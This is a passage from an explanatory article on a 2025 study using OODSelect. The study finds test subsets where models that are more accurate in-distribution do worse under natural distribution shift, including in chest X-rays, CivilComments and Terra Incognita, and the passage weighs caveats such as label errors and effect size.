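In a second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often it does happen. They searched natural test sets for groups of images on which the usual pattern reverses. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on data from the training distribution.

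On Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 across all test images from the new camera site, but −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 images, about a sixth of the total. On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, it was 0.86 overall and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. The table shows the largest subset of each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. CivilComments is a text dataset for recognising toxic comments.

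| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The first paper faulted the natural benchmarks for lacking harmful shifts, but these results suggest that many of them do contain such shifts and that averaging over all images hides them. At the wildlife site, the subset includes half-hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images outside it resemble the training data, such as bobcats in the middle of the frame by day. In the X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) or an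 enlarged central chest area.

Searching through thousands of images for a negative correlation might turn one up by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation.

Wrong labels are harder to rule out. A better model will more often give the true answer for a mislabelled X-ray and be marked wrong, as happens to a model that recognises the meadowlark in Waterbirds. Mislabelled images could produce a negative correlation without any spurious feature. The researchers checked the images that models most often got wrong and found correlations near zero, which suggests that difficulty and label errors are not the main cause. The check is not conclusive, because an image that nearly every model gets wrong cannot show much of a trend.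 Still, label errors could hardly account for 77% of the X-rays.

A negative correlation also shows only that accuracy falls fairly consistently, and the fall may be small. The X-ray subset makes up 77% of the test images, yet overall accuracy still rises with accuracy at home. So for each point lost on the subset, models must gain more than 3.3 points on the remaining 23%. The better models may therefore lose very little on the subset. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. Those percentages appear to be the sizes of subsets with a correlation of about −0.3, which is too weak to imply that the top model comes last.

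The models in the study were also fairly small by current standards. The image models ranged from older networks to vision transformers, and the text models ranged from BERT to GPT-2. Larger models trained on more varied data may rely on different clues.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released the subsets, so other researchers can test more directly whether gains on Waterbirds carry over to natural shifts. If group DRO or last-layer retraining beat ERM on the X-ray subset without losing much accuracy on the other images, that would be better evidence of transfer than an average over the whole test set. But a method could gain on the subset by being less accurate on its training distribution, so the comparison would need to control for that accuracy, as Taori and colleagues do.
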